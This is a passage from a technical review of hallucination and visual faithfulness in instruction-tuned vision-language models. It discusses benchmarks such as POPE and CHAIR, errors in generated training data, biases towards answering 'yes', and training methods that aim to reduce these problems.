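| MiniGPT-4 | Short caption | 24.7 | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Brief description | 116.2 | 9.2% | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | Short caption | 8.5 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Brief description | 7.5 | 2.5% | 3.4% |

LLaVA's rates nearly doubled with the second request. Li and colleagues suggest that InstructBLIP does best because it was trained mostly on short answers from public datasets, while the other models were trained on long generated responses that may contain errors. This is only a correlation. The models also differ in design and in which parts were trained, and an eight-word caption leaves little room for mistakes.

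### Yes-or-no questions

To get a steadier measure, Li and colleagues built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). It asks six questions about each of 500 COCO pictures, such as "Is there a car in the image?" Three of the objects are present and three are absent. The absent ones come from one of three sources:

- **Random:** any object that isn't in the picture.
- **Popular:** the most common objects in the whole collection.
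- **Adversarial:** objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a traffic light for a picture of cars.

A model that always says "yes" gets three of the six questions right, for an accuracy of 50%. Half of its "yes" answers are correct, so its precision is 0.5. It also finds every object that is present, so its recall is 1. This gives

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

When half the correct answers are "yes", a model can get an F1 of 67% by always saying "yes", without using the picture. A model that always says "no" has the same accuracy but an F1 of 0.

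Some early models came close to this. MultiModal-GPT, built on Flamingo's design, answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question, and LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in each set.

| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, popular | Accuracy, adversarial | "Yes" answers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 99.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
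| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% | 69.0% |

Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR, because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question. But a model that nearly always answers "yes" will score about 67% whatever the wording, so LLaVA was a poor choice for this check.

A second check is more convincing. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 objects, and only five of these appeared in its captions. POPE seems to reflect what a model with more balanced answers would write in a description.

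Researchers still use POPE. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds a similar test based on Pascal VOC, another image collection, with one present and three absent objects per picture. A model that always answered "yes" would be right only 25% of the time.

### Errors in the generated data

In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how often the responses in two training sets misdescribe their pictures. They looked for mentions of objects that are not in the picture, wrong attributes such as colour or size, and wrong relations, such as describing people as flying kites when they are sitting and watching. The table gives the share of sentences with each kind of error, before and after cleaning.

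| Dataset | Absent object | Wrong relation | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 28.1% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| LLaVA, cleaned | 8.3% | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 22.6% | 35.6% | 31.6% |
| MiniGPT-4, cleaned | 13.3% | 21.7% | 23.8% |

These rates are rough because they rely on other models. An object detector checked for the objects, and BLIP, an older image-text model, checked whether the relations and attributes matched the picture. Either could flag a true statement as an error. The method may overcount errors, since it flagged nearly as many sentences in MiniGPT-4's data, which human editors had corrected, as in LLaVA's, which GPT-4 wrote without access to the pictures.

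HalluciDoctor cleans the data by cross-checking each claim against several models.

1. A parser splits the response into objects, attributes and relations.
2. ChatGPT writes a question for each of these.
3. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 answer the question from the picture.
4. A language model trained to compare answers scores how well each one agrees with the original claim, from 0 to 1. If the average is below 0.5, ChatGPT removes the claim and smooths the sentence.

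If a response mentions traffic lights and the three answers score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for agreement with it, the average is 0.37 and the mention is removed. The rationale is that models tend to disagree about invented content, but an error they share would remain.

Yu and colleagues then trained MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, another open model from 2023, on the original and the cleaned LLaVA data. They asked each model to describe 500 new pictures in detail and measured the share of sentences that mentioned an object that was not in the picture.

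| Training data | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 35.0% | 32.6% |
| LLaVA, cleaned | 19.6% | 22.2% |
| LLaVA, cleaned, with synthetic pictures added | 16.6% | 19.3% |

Cleaning reduced the rate by 44% for MiniGPT-4 and 32% for mPLUG-Owl. This is causal evidence, since the model and the number of examples stayed the same and only the responses changed. The descriptions were also similar in length, so the improvement didn't come just from shorter descriptions. MiniGPT-4's total score on MME, the test of yes-or-no questions about pictures, rose from 1,149 to 1,207.

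It is less certain that the improvement came from removing errors. The cleaning deleted any claim that the three models failed to confirm, including true claims about things that are hard to see, and shortened the responses by about 9%. Some of the benefit may have come from removing difficult details. A useful control would have been a version of the dataset with the same number of correct claims deleted.

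### Common objects

Models tend to invent common objects. Li and colleagues found that the ten most common of the 80 kinds of object in COCO accounted for 42% to 55% of the objects that each of four models hallucinated. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

They conclude that models hallucinate objects that are frequent in their instruction data. That may be right, but the evidence is a correlation, and they counted frequencies in COCO rather than in the instruction data. The ten most common objects make up a large share of all the objects in COCO, so even errors made at random, in proportion to each object's frequency, would often involve them. Objects that are common in COCO may also be common in the backbone's training text and the encoder's training images.

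The synthetic pictures in HalluciDoctor come closer to testing the cause. Yu and colleagues inserted often-hallucinated objects into scenes where they rarely appear, to weaken the association between objects that usually occur together. To choose the scenes, they multiplied two factors. The first, n*/nᵢ, favours scenes where the hallucinated object is rare. The second, mᵢ/n*, favours scenes where it would still be plausible. In the usual case n* cancels, leaving

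score = mᵢ / nᵢ

Here nᵢ is how often the scene's object appears with the hallucinated object, and mᵢ is how often it appears with the hallucinated object's most frequent companion. Suppose the model hallucinates cars, and cars appear most often with roads. If benches appear with roads 200 times but with cars only 10 times, a scene with a bench scores 200/10 = 20 and is a good place to insert a car.

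Adding these pictures lowered the hallucination rate by about three more percentage points for both models. This supports the idea that associations in the data matter, but the models also trained on more examples, including new pictures.

### Learning to say yes

Generated data can bias a model towards answering "yes" as well as teach it false details. When Xu and colleagues trained their Vision-Flan models on increasing amounts of LLaVA's GPT-4-written data, the models answered "yes" more often on POPE, even about absent objects. The starting model stayed the same while the amount of data changed, so the data caused the shift. However, training on just 1,000 examples did not lower the POPE score, which was 86.1, compared with 85.9 before.

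A model can become biased towards answering "yes" even if every response in its training data is correct. As with answer length, when a model can't determine which response is right, it learns to match the proportions in its training data, which may be nearly all "yes". The original LLaVA once answered "yes" when asked whether a fridge contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt, when it contained yogurt and strawberries. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model processed the picture as a "bag of patches" and didn't capture how the parts related, but a bias towards "yes" would produce the same mistake.

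Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, tried to correct the bias with LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 instructions written by GPT-4. Besides ordinary instructions, it includes misleading ones that mention an absent object or activity, give a real object the wrong attribute, or contain a false fact, such as a wrong name or date. The correct response to a misleading instruction rejects the mistake. Experts who checked 500 examples found only 85% of the responses acceptable.

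When LRV-Instruction replaced LLaVA's data in mPLUG-Owl's training, accuracy on MME questions rose from 55% to 78% where the answer was "no" and from 62% to 69% where it was "yes". But the two datasets also differ in their tasks, picture annotations and answer length, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of LRV-Instruction's misleading instructions.

Another experiment changed only the mix of ordinary and misleading examples in the training data. With no misleading examples, the model answered fewer than 10% of misleading test instructions correctly. With one misleading example for every two ordinary ones, its accuracy on these instructions was at least 50%. With equal numbers, it was at least 80%, and accuracy on ordinary instructions was still 92%. With misleading examples alone, accuracy on ordinary instructions was only 10%.

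This is strong causal evidence that a lack of negative examples produces the bias. The balanced model did well on both kinds of instruction, so it wasn't just saying "no" more often. But GPT-4 wrote the training and test instructions in the same way, and the misleading ones may have been recognisable from their wording alone.

POPE's fixed wording gives fewer clues, and the gains there were uneven. mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 52% to 86% with randomly chosen absent objects, but only from 60% to 65% with adversarial ones. The model seems to have learned to reject unlikely objects much better than plausible ones. (Li and colleagues measured only 50.7% for the original model on the adversarial questions, which would make the gain larger.)

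The results for MiniGPT-4 are harder to reconcile. Liu and colleagues report that training on LRV-Instruction raised its MME accuracy to 58% on "yes" questions and 68% on "no" questions. If its accuracy on one were independent of its accuracy on the other, the model would answer both questions about a picture correctly 39% of the time. Du and colleagues' MiniGPT-4, trained on the same data, scored only 3.1% on the perception questions. The set-ups evidently differed in some important way, possibly in how they handled the answer format.

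Learning to answer "no" also doesn't guarantee better descriptions. In Yu and colleagues' tests, switching from LLaVA's data to LRV-Instruction lowered MiniGPT-4's share of sentences that mention an absent object from 35.0% to 24.9%, but mPLUG-Owl's only from 32.6% to 30.8%. mPLUG-Owl's share of sentences that give a wrong attribute rose from 29.1% to 32.1%.

Two later studies add to the evidence that training data affect POPE scores. *See Different, Think Better* (2025) trains LLaVA-1.5 on instructions about deliberately varied pictures. Each of four separate subsets of 4,201 instructions improved its POPE results, so the gain is unlikely to be a chance difference between runs.

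In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on RefCOCO lowered the model's POPE accuracy. RefCOCO consists of phrases that people wrote to pick out objects in pictures. Because these phrases refer to objects that are present, the lack of examples about absent objects may have done more harm than any errors in the data.

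### Details too small to see

A response can be accurate and still teach a model to guess if it mentions something the model can't make out. LLaVA's description of the car park photograph mentions a third car in the right background. Its annotated box spans 3.1% of the picture's width and 4.6% of its height. At LLaVA's input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the car measures about 7 by 10 pixels, roughly a third of the area of one patch.

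The encoder may keep little information about a car that small, but training still rewards the model for mentioning it. The model can lower its loss by learning that car parks usually contain other cars. If 80% of similar training pictures have a car in the background, the model's best available guess is that a car is present with probability 0.8, so it will often describe a car in pictures that have none. Correcting errors in the training responses wouldn't prevent this, because the response that mentions the small car is already correct.

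*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) found that models with up to 7 billion parameters struggled to learn from long, detailed captions without also learning to hallucinate. The researchers' remedy, KnowAda, adapts the captions to what a model already knows and can see. They tested it by splitting each generated caption into separate statements and judging each one. Training on the adapted captions reduced hallucination while keeping the descriptions detailed.

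This is causal evidence that the right level of detail depends on the model. It doesn't show that the encoder is the limiting part, since KnowAda is based on what the whole model knows. It also offers another explanation for HalluciDoctor's success, because three models of the time are likely to disagree about details that are hard to see.

### Questions the picture can't answer

LLaVA's data also lack examples of admitting uncertainty. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only questions with definite answers. The full prompt defines these as questions about something that is either visible in the picture or clearly not in it, and rules out any that GPT-4 couldn't answer confidently. For the car park photograph, GPT-4 could have asked whether there was a dog, but not where the people were driving.

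GPT-4 was allowed to ask about absent things but seems to have rarely done so, since the LRV-Instruction paper lists LLaVA's data among the datasets without challenging negative instructions. GPT-4 had only captions and bounding boxes, which could rarely establish that something was absent.

The rule discouraged guessing, but it also left no questions that called for the response "The image doesn't show this." When Liu and colleagues tested text-only GPT-4 on ScienceQA, it often replied that it lacked the necessary picture or diagram, but their rules for writing the data kept such replies out of the training set.

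LRV-Instruction doesn't fill the gap, because its misleading instructions have definite answers that can be checked against the picture, such as that there is no dog. Answering that a destination is unknown requires the model to recognise what the picture can't show. LLaVA-1.5 gave this kind of answer far more often when its prompt asked for the response "Unanswerable", so it evidently had some of this ability but seldom used it without that instruction.

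Adding unanswerable questions to the training data might make this behaviour the default. The LRV-Instruction results suggest that their proportion would need to be chosen carefully, since a model trained mostly on such questions could start to call answerable ones unanswerable.

### Auditing training data in 2026

*Evian* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automatic check can find good examples in a badly damaged dataset. The dataset combined 50,000 examples that an earlier filter had selected as clean with 250,000 others into which a language model had inserted subtle mistakes, such as a wrong colour, an invented object, a hasty conclusion or a false fact.

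Jia and colleagues' method first separates a response into visual description, inferences and outside knowledge. A vision-language model then rates each part from 1 to 5, and the average is the example's score. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B on the 10,000 highest-scoring examples and compared it with the same model trained on other selections.

| Training data | POPE | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
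| All 300,000 examples | 78.17 | 63.77 |
| Random 10,000 | 75.50 | 63.18 |
| Evian's top 10,000 | 79.87 | 70.20 |
| Top 10,000 by match with the picture alone | 68.56 | 65.36 |

Evian's selection gave the best results, and only the data differed, so the choice of examples caused the improvement. But the gain on POPE over the full dataset was only 1.7 points, even though five sixths of its examples contained a planted mistake.

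The last row is puzzling, because choosing the responses that best matched their pictures produced more hallucination than choosing at random. Jia and colleagues argue that rating how well a response matches its picture is not enough to catch subtle hallucinations. That could explain a lack of improvement, but not a score seven points below random selection. Each selection probably also changed the mix of tasks and answer formats, which can affect scores on a yes-or-no test such as POPE.

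The scoring rules also favour responses that include inferences and outside facts, regardless of faithfulness. A response with neither gets a 2 on each, so a flawless plain description scores (2 + 2 + 5) / 3 = 3. A response that clearly contradicts the picture can score (5 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 4 if its reasoning is sound and its outside facts are correct. Evian therefore selects partly for informative responses, which may explain why its advantage was larger on the overall average than on POPE.

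Researchers could test more directly how much errors matter by training one model on the 250,000 altered examples and another on the same examples with their original responses. The two training sets would differ only in the errors.

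## Does a tuned model use the image or answer from language habits?

Another possible explanation for LLaVA's "yes" to the question about strawberry-flavoured yogurt is a language prior, the answer a model would favour from the words alone. Strawberry is a common yogurt flavour, so the question itself may have led the model to say "yes". One way to check would be to remove the strawberries from the picture and ask again. If the model still said "yes", the strawberries probably didn't cause the original answer.

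### How much training rewards looking

A model can lower its loss by using the picture, the words or both. If it predicts the response A as well as possible from the instruction Q alone, its expected loss is the conditional entropy H(A | Q), a measure of how uncertain the response is once the instruction is known. If it also uses the picture X, the lowest possible expected loss is H(A | X, Q). The most that looking can save is therefore

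I(A; X | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | X, Q)

This is the information that the picture adds about the response once the instruction is known.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 from the text alone. Its loss is −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Using the image can reduce that loss to zero at most, a drop of 0.105 nats. If the text leaves four options equally likely, the image can reduce the loss by up to 1.386 nats, about 13 times as much.

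Using the image can reduce a model's loss most on questions with rare answers. If 90% of the answers to a type of yes-or-no question are "yes", a model without the image minimizes its average loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its loss is then 0.105 nats on each "yes" example and 2.303 on each "no" example, for an average of 0.325. Using the image could remove at most this loss, about 71% of which comes from the 10% of examples with the answer "no". With equal numbers of each answer, the maximum reduction rises to 0.693 nats per question, which is another reason to include questions about absent objects.

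In a long response, the earlier words also make much of what follows easy to predict. After "The image features a black sport", a model can easily predict "utility vehicle" without the picture, whereas the picture is more useful for predicting "black".

These figures limit how much a model can gain by using the image, but they don't imply that it will ignore the image. With enough training, it should learn to use the image even when the gain is small. It may learn this slowly, though, because the backbone already has strong language priors from pretraining.

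Zhou and colleagues estimate how much a trained model uses the picture by replacing it with random noise:

VC = log pθ(A | X, Q) − log pθ(A | noise, Q)

If the picture raises the probability of the response from 0.3 to 0.6, the visual contribution (VC) is 0.69. The measure may overstate how much the model uses the picture, because noise is an unfamiliar input that could disrupt the model's predictions in other ways.

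Developers can also select training questions that can't be answered from their wording alone. In *DV-SFT*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about documents, using a small text-only model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token. They kept a question only if the perplexity of the answer was above 100 without the document and below 10 with it, so the document had to lower the average loss by more than log(100/10), or about 2.3 nats per token.

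### Less faithful than what?

Whether tuning makes a model less faithful to the image depends on what the model is compared with.

- **The same model before instruction tuning.** This shows what the tuning changed. Xu and colleagues' model rose from 51.9 to 85.9 on POPE, so it used the picture much better after tuning.
- **The vision encoder alone.** This shows how much of the available visual information reaches the answer. A tuned model can improve on its earlier self and still do worse than its encoder.
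- **A model tuned on different data or with a different loss.** This shows which training works better, but both models could be better or worse than they were before tuning.

### Forgotten image classification

Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared LLaVA, Otter, InstructBLIP and LENS with their image encoders on image classification. The pictures came from four standard datasets, including handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The prompt listed the possible labels and asked the model to choose one, and GPT-3.5 judged the response. Most of the models did worse than their encoders alone, though the smaller InstructBLIP was an exception on CIFAR-10.

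Catastrophic forgetting means that a model loses an earlier ability when it is trained on something new. The term doesn't quite fit LLaVA here, because its encoder, CLIP, stayed frozen and kept all its features. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the text of each label, so its answer is always one of the labels, whereas LLaVA has to write the label itself.

Some of the errors came from not following the format. LENS listed eight of the ten CIFAR-10 labels for one picture, and InstructBLIP described an aquarium fish as "a picture of a fish in a tank". Others were misreadings of the image. For example, LLaVA misread a 0 as an 8.

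Zhai and colleagues then trained LLaVA further on one collection at a time, updating either the connector alone or the connector with LoRA on the backbone. At first, training on one collection also improved classification on others. After three epochs, performance on the other collections had fallen below the same model's earlier results, and the model sometimes ignored the question and answered with text related to its new training data. These losses came from training on a single narrow task.

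Broader instruction data can give much better results. Xu and colleagues tested models on the same four collections, using Vicuna to judge the answers. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 73.3%, Vision-Flan Base 87.2% and Vision-Flan Chat 84.0%. All three have the same encoder and backbone, so the training data probably explain most of the 14-point gap between LLaVA-1.5 and Vision-Flan Base. But Vision-Flan's tasks include classifying general objects, so its models had been trained on this kind of question. The comparison also has no score for the encoder alone, so we can't tell whether Vision-Flan closed the gap that Zhai and colleagues found.

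### Visual information that models don't use

Fu and Bonnen compared each model with its own encoder on tasks that depend less on naming things. They also ran each model with a blank picture to see how it answered from the words alone. The table gives accuracy for the models that use a CLIP encoder.

| Task | Encoder alone | Model with picture | Model with blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer? | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
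| Match a point across two views of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Match a painting's style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Find the picture of a different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

The picture raised the model's accuracy on the distance question by only half a point. Several other results were also almost the same with and without the picture.

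However, the comparison favours the encoder. For the three matching tasks with points or parts, Fu and Bonnen compared the encoder's features at the marked positions and chose the most similar option. This gives the encoder the positions and the method, while the model has to find the labelled dots and work out the task from the question. Part of the gap may therefore come from difficulty finding the dots or understanding the instruction. Two of the model's scores are also well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a bias towards certain answer letters.

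Fu and Bonnen ruled out some other explanations for the gap. They added up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt and tuned them on 1,000 examples of the task. This helped only slightly, so better wording is unlikely to close the gap. They could still solve the tasks using visual features from the connector and most layers of the backbone, so the information hadn't disappeared on the way.

Yang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Visual Degradation in MLLMs via Spatial-Spectral Visual Anchor Learning*, argue instead that visual information degrades inside the backbone. They found that the vectors for visual tokens become much less similar to the original input in deeper layers. But a vector can change direction without losing information, for example if a layer converts a visual feature into something closer to a word. Fu and Bonnen test for information loss more directly, by checking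 whether the information can still be read.

It is less clear how Fu and Bonnen's results bear on visual instruction tuning. They describe their main test models as having frozen backbones, with only the connector trained on LLaVA-1.5's data, so these models may have used the image poorly because their backbones were never trained to use it. But Fu and Bonnen also found a drop from encoder to model in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, so freezing the backbone can't be the whole explanation.

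Newer studies also find that models encode visual information they don't use in their answers. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether models can judge the slant of a surface from its texture. It examined the vision components of four models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, and traced the failure to the connection between visual features and the language model. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) raised the accuracy of several model families without training them, by masking the image to highlight regions that the deeper layers had already picked out. Since the parameters didn't change, the models must already have been able to use this evidence.

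One reason may be that models depend on having a word for what they see. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models had to match shapes, faces or parts of objects. The gap between their internal features and their answers was much larger for things without names. Teaching the models made-up names helped but strengthened a shortcut through language. Training directly on the matching task improved visual comparison without such names.

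Evidence from internal features can mislead in both directions. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cautions that it can overstate how much a model relies on the picture unless researchers also remove the picture as a control. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) notes that failing to read information from averaged features doesn't prove it is absent. But sometimes the encoder is the limit. For example, models learned to read the text hidden in coarse shapes well only when the encoder was trained.

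### When text contradicts the picture

A model may be able to use the picture but rely more on text when the two conflict. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding a short text to questions about pictures. The text supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant. The prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors.

They considered only cases in which the model gave different answers from the picture alone and the text alone. Their text preference ratio is

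TPR = text answers / (text answers + picture answers)

If a model chose the text's answer 60 times, the picture's 20 times and something else 20 times, its TPR would be 60/80, or 75%. The next table shows results on VQAv2 with misleading text.

| Model | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, misleading text | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
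| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered most questions correctly without misleading text, so it could evidently read many of the pictures. Adding misleading text lowered its accuracy by 51 points because the model usually followed the text. Larger versions were less affected but still lost a lot of accuracy. In Phi-3.5, putting the text before the picture increased the preference for text.

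The same bias could be a security problem, because a phishing site might insert another company's name in its code. Deng and colleagues asked models to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code. Misleading code lowered Molmo-7B's accuracy from 87.4% to 41.4% but hardly changed GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet's.

Deng and colleagues found that training a model on only 1,000 relevant examples helped far more than instructing it to focus on the picture. They divided the examples equally among text-only tasks, ordinary questions about pictures, and questions with supporting, misleading or irrelevant text.

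| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | No added text | Supporting text | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5% | 92.3% | 28.7% |
| With an instruction to focus on the picture | 79.5% | 92.3% | 34.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 77.5% | 87.6% | 71.3% |

The fine-tuned model lost five points with supporting text, so it relied somewhat less on text in general. Without the text-only examples, the training could make models disregard text indiscriminately. The benefit also carried over unevenly to other tasks. Average accuracy across the three kinds of text rose from 46.4% to 72.3% on website brands, but only from 41.0% to 41.6% on visual mathematics.

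Deng and colleagues suggest that models rely more on text because they train on far more of it. With N text examples and M multimodal ones, their upper bound on the expected loss includes a penalty of M/(N + M) · ε for text and N/(N + M) · ε for multimodal data, where ε measures the mismatch between the two. If 99% of the examples are text, the penalties are 0.01ε and 0.99ε. The larger multimodal penalty could explain weaker performance on images, but it doesn't directly predict which source a model will follow when text and image conflict. The success of just 1,000 examples suggests that what the model trained on last may matter more than the overall balance.

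Models vary widely in whether they follow the image or the text when the two conflict. In *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, which used simple computer-generated scenes, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in only 9.2% of conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. Building a vision-language model on a language backbone therefore doesn't always make it prefer text.

### Evidence against a general loss

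Several results suggest that tuned models don't answer mainly from language habits. POPE scores rose with the encoder frozen, so the tuned model made better use of the same visual features, although some of the gain may come from learning the yes-or-no format.

MMVP is a stricter test because it uses the same question for two similar pictures with different answers. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer twice and gets no pairs right, while random guessing between two options gets 25% of pairs right. Yang and colleagues' baseline, a Qwen2.5-7B backbone with a SigLIP2 encoder and ordinary visual instruction tuning, got 52.67%. It clearly used the pictures, but it failed on almost half of the pairs.

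Answering questions about documents also requires the image, since the answer to a question such as "What is the total on this invoice?" can rarely be guessed from the question alone. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95.97 on DocVQA before any further tuning. Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, scored almost the same before it was trained on the hidden-text images.

A language prior is harmful when it overrides clear visual evidence, but the backbone's knowledge of language can also help a model make sense of an unclear picture or weak visual features. Takishita, Gala and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* by blocking some of the exchange of information between visual tokens in three models with CLIP encoders. They found that CLIP's features already contain meaning that the backbone can read, and their results suggest that the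 backbone can make up for some missing context.

Conversely, a picture can override a model's stored knowledge. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues used pictures that contradict common sense and traced the conflict to a small set of attention heads in the backbone. They could steer the model towards its stored knowledge by changing those heads.

Other tests still show strong language habits in recent models. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering* (2026) used images with only a few cues to distance, such as relative size. No model, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5, did significantly better than chance at judging which object was closer, and most were biased towards answering "near". A specialised depth model did much better on the same images.

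Optical illusions can also test whether a model uses the image or relies on memory. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered well-known illusions so that the right answer changed, and many models kept their original answer. They may have recognised the illusion and repeated what text about it usually concludes. Famous illusions are an extreme case, because the backbone's training text probably includes many explanations of them.

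### Learning to write the instruction

When Zhou and colleagues' method, L2T (Learning to Instruct), adds the instruction to the loss, the most that the picture can save becomes

I(Q, A; X) = I(Q; X) + I(A; X | Q)

The extra term, I(Q; X), is the information the image gives about the question. It is large for specific questions and near zero for a stock request such as "Describe the image", so the method leaves stock phrases out of the loss.

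For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method modestly reduced hallucination on most tests.

| Measure | Standard training | L2T |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, adversarial questions | 85.17% | 85.60% |
| Captions with an absent object (CHAIRₛ) | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| Absent objects among all mentioned (CHAIRᵢ) | 13.4% | 11.8% |
| Hallucination rate on MMHAL-Bench, judged by GPT-4 | 68% | 53% |

In a smaller model, VC rose by 9%, so the picture contributed more to its predictions. Its loss was also slightly higher on training data and lower on new data, which suggests less overfitting.

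The large gains in captioning are harder to interpret. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved by an average of 14.1% on five captioning tests, but most of this came from a 64% gain on RefCOCO. The average gain on the other four was 1.6%. RefCOCO's captions are short phrases that identify one object, so training the model to write questions about particular objects may have helped it match that style as well as recognize what is in the image.

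### Training on the visual tokens

Another approach gives the visual tokens their own targets. Zhao and colleagues' method, DV-SFT, does this for pictures of text, where the right target is easy to define.

1. Find the words in a document image and their positions with text-recognition software, or draw a text document as an image with the words at known positions.
2. Label the visual token at the end of each word with that word. If the word has several tokens, use only the first.
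3. Train the model to predict this label from the visual token, as well as predicting the answer to the question.

The total loss is

loss = loss on answers + 0.002 × loss on visual tokens

The visual loss has a small weight because the model is very bad at predicting visual tokens at first. In a test on 1,024 examples, the initial losses were 0.98 for answers and 24.30 for visual tokens. Weighting reduces the visual loss to 0.049, or 5% of the answer loss. Larger weights harmed performance. The method also gives some probability to other words in the same image, because the encoder mixes information between patches.

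Zhao and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. The next table gives averages for three tests similar to the training data and four others.

| Starting model | Similar tests, ordinary SFT | Similar tests, DV-SFT | Other tests, ordinary SFT | Other tests, DV-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 84.06 | 84.47 | 75.45 | 75.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.71 | 89.01 | 81.71 | 81.85 |
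| Qwen3-1.7B, with no earlier training on images | 74.04 | 74.59 | 58.48 | 59.43 |

The gains are consistent but all below one point, so they could partly reflect variation between training runs. In a more informative test, the models transcribed pages of randomly ordered words, where a language prior is little help. DV-SFT's advantage was larger on these pages than on ordinary text. DV-SFT is hard to extend to photographs, because a patch of fur or sky has no single correct word.

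Some researchers instead train a model to reconstruct the original picture from its visual tokens. This penalises the loss of any visible detail, even detail that no training question covers. But it requires an extra component to produce the picture, and Zhao and colleagues argue that reproducing exact pixels conflicts with capturing meaning. For example, reproducing every leaf on a tree does little to help a model answer questions about the tree.

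Yang and colleagues use features from a second vision network as the target. They also add four learned vectors that take in information from that network during training and remain in use afterwards. With a CLIP encoder and a Qwen2.5-7B backbone, their method raised the MMVP score from 33.47% to 41.33% and the score on a test of spatial relationships and counting from 58.97% to 65.44%. The POPE score rose only slightly, from 85.88% to 86.10%.

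The MMVP gain may not be very stable. When Yang and colleagues varied the number of learned vectors from 4 to 24, the score ranged from 36.67% to 42.67% with no clear trend. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 in the baseline raised the MMVP score by 19.2 points, more than twice the gain from the new method. The choice of encoder therefore has a large effect on this test, even if the backbone is the main limit on other tests.

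### Preference tuning for faithfulness

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a good response without directly lowering that of a similar response with an invented detail. Preference tuning can target the difference. Suppose the better response is "A black car beside a bicycle" and the worse one is "A black car beside a bench". In DPO, the loss depends on

log pθ(y⁺ | X, Q) − log pθ(y⁻ | X, Q)

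The two responses share the words "A black car beside a", so the terms for those words cancel exactly, leaving only the choice between "bicycle" and "bench". The model needs the picture to make that choice. In ordinary fine-tuning, this choice would be one small term among many.

The method can still teach a language habit. If the worse responses are usually longer or mention common objects, a model can learn to write less or avoid those objects without looking. Developers could guard against this by matching the length and style of the two responses, or by using the same response with a right and a wrong picture. With the wrong picture, the comparison becomes

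log pθ(y | X, Q) − log pθ(y | X′, Q)

where X′ is the wrong picture. The words are identical on both sides, so a model can increase this difference only by using the picture.

The DPO experiment that restored LLaVA-1.5-13B's text ability also improved its open-ended answers about images. But Gemini rated several qualities at once, so the gain can't be attributed to faithfulness alone.

### Does reasoning training help?

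Many recent models undergo reinforcement learning after instruction tuning, often with a reward for a correct final answer. This reward has the same weakness as the standard loss. If a model can answer correctly from the text alone 90% of the time, using the image can raise its average reward by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Writing out the reasoning could help by letting the model describe the relevant details before it answers. But if it first wrongly writes that the fridge contains strawberry yogurt, a later "yes" follows from that sentence, and the mistake becomes harder to correct. Some methods therefore also reward outputs that are consistent with the image. Zhao and colleagues consider these methods effective at improving visual understanding, though still indirect.

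There isn't enough evidence here to say whether reasoning training generally makes models more faithful to the image. Training Qwen3-VL-8B in separate perception and reasoning stages worked slightly better than using a merged stage, but the scores mix perception with mathematics and don't isolate faithfulness.

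## Is visual instruction data still needed?

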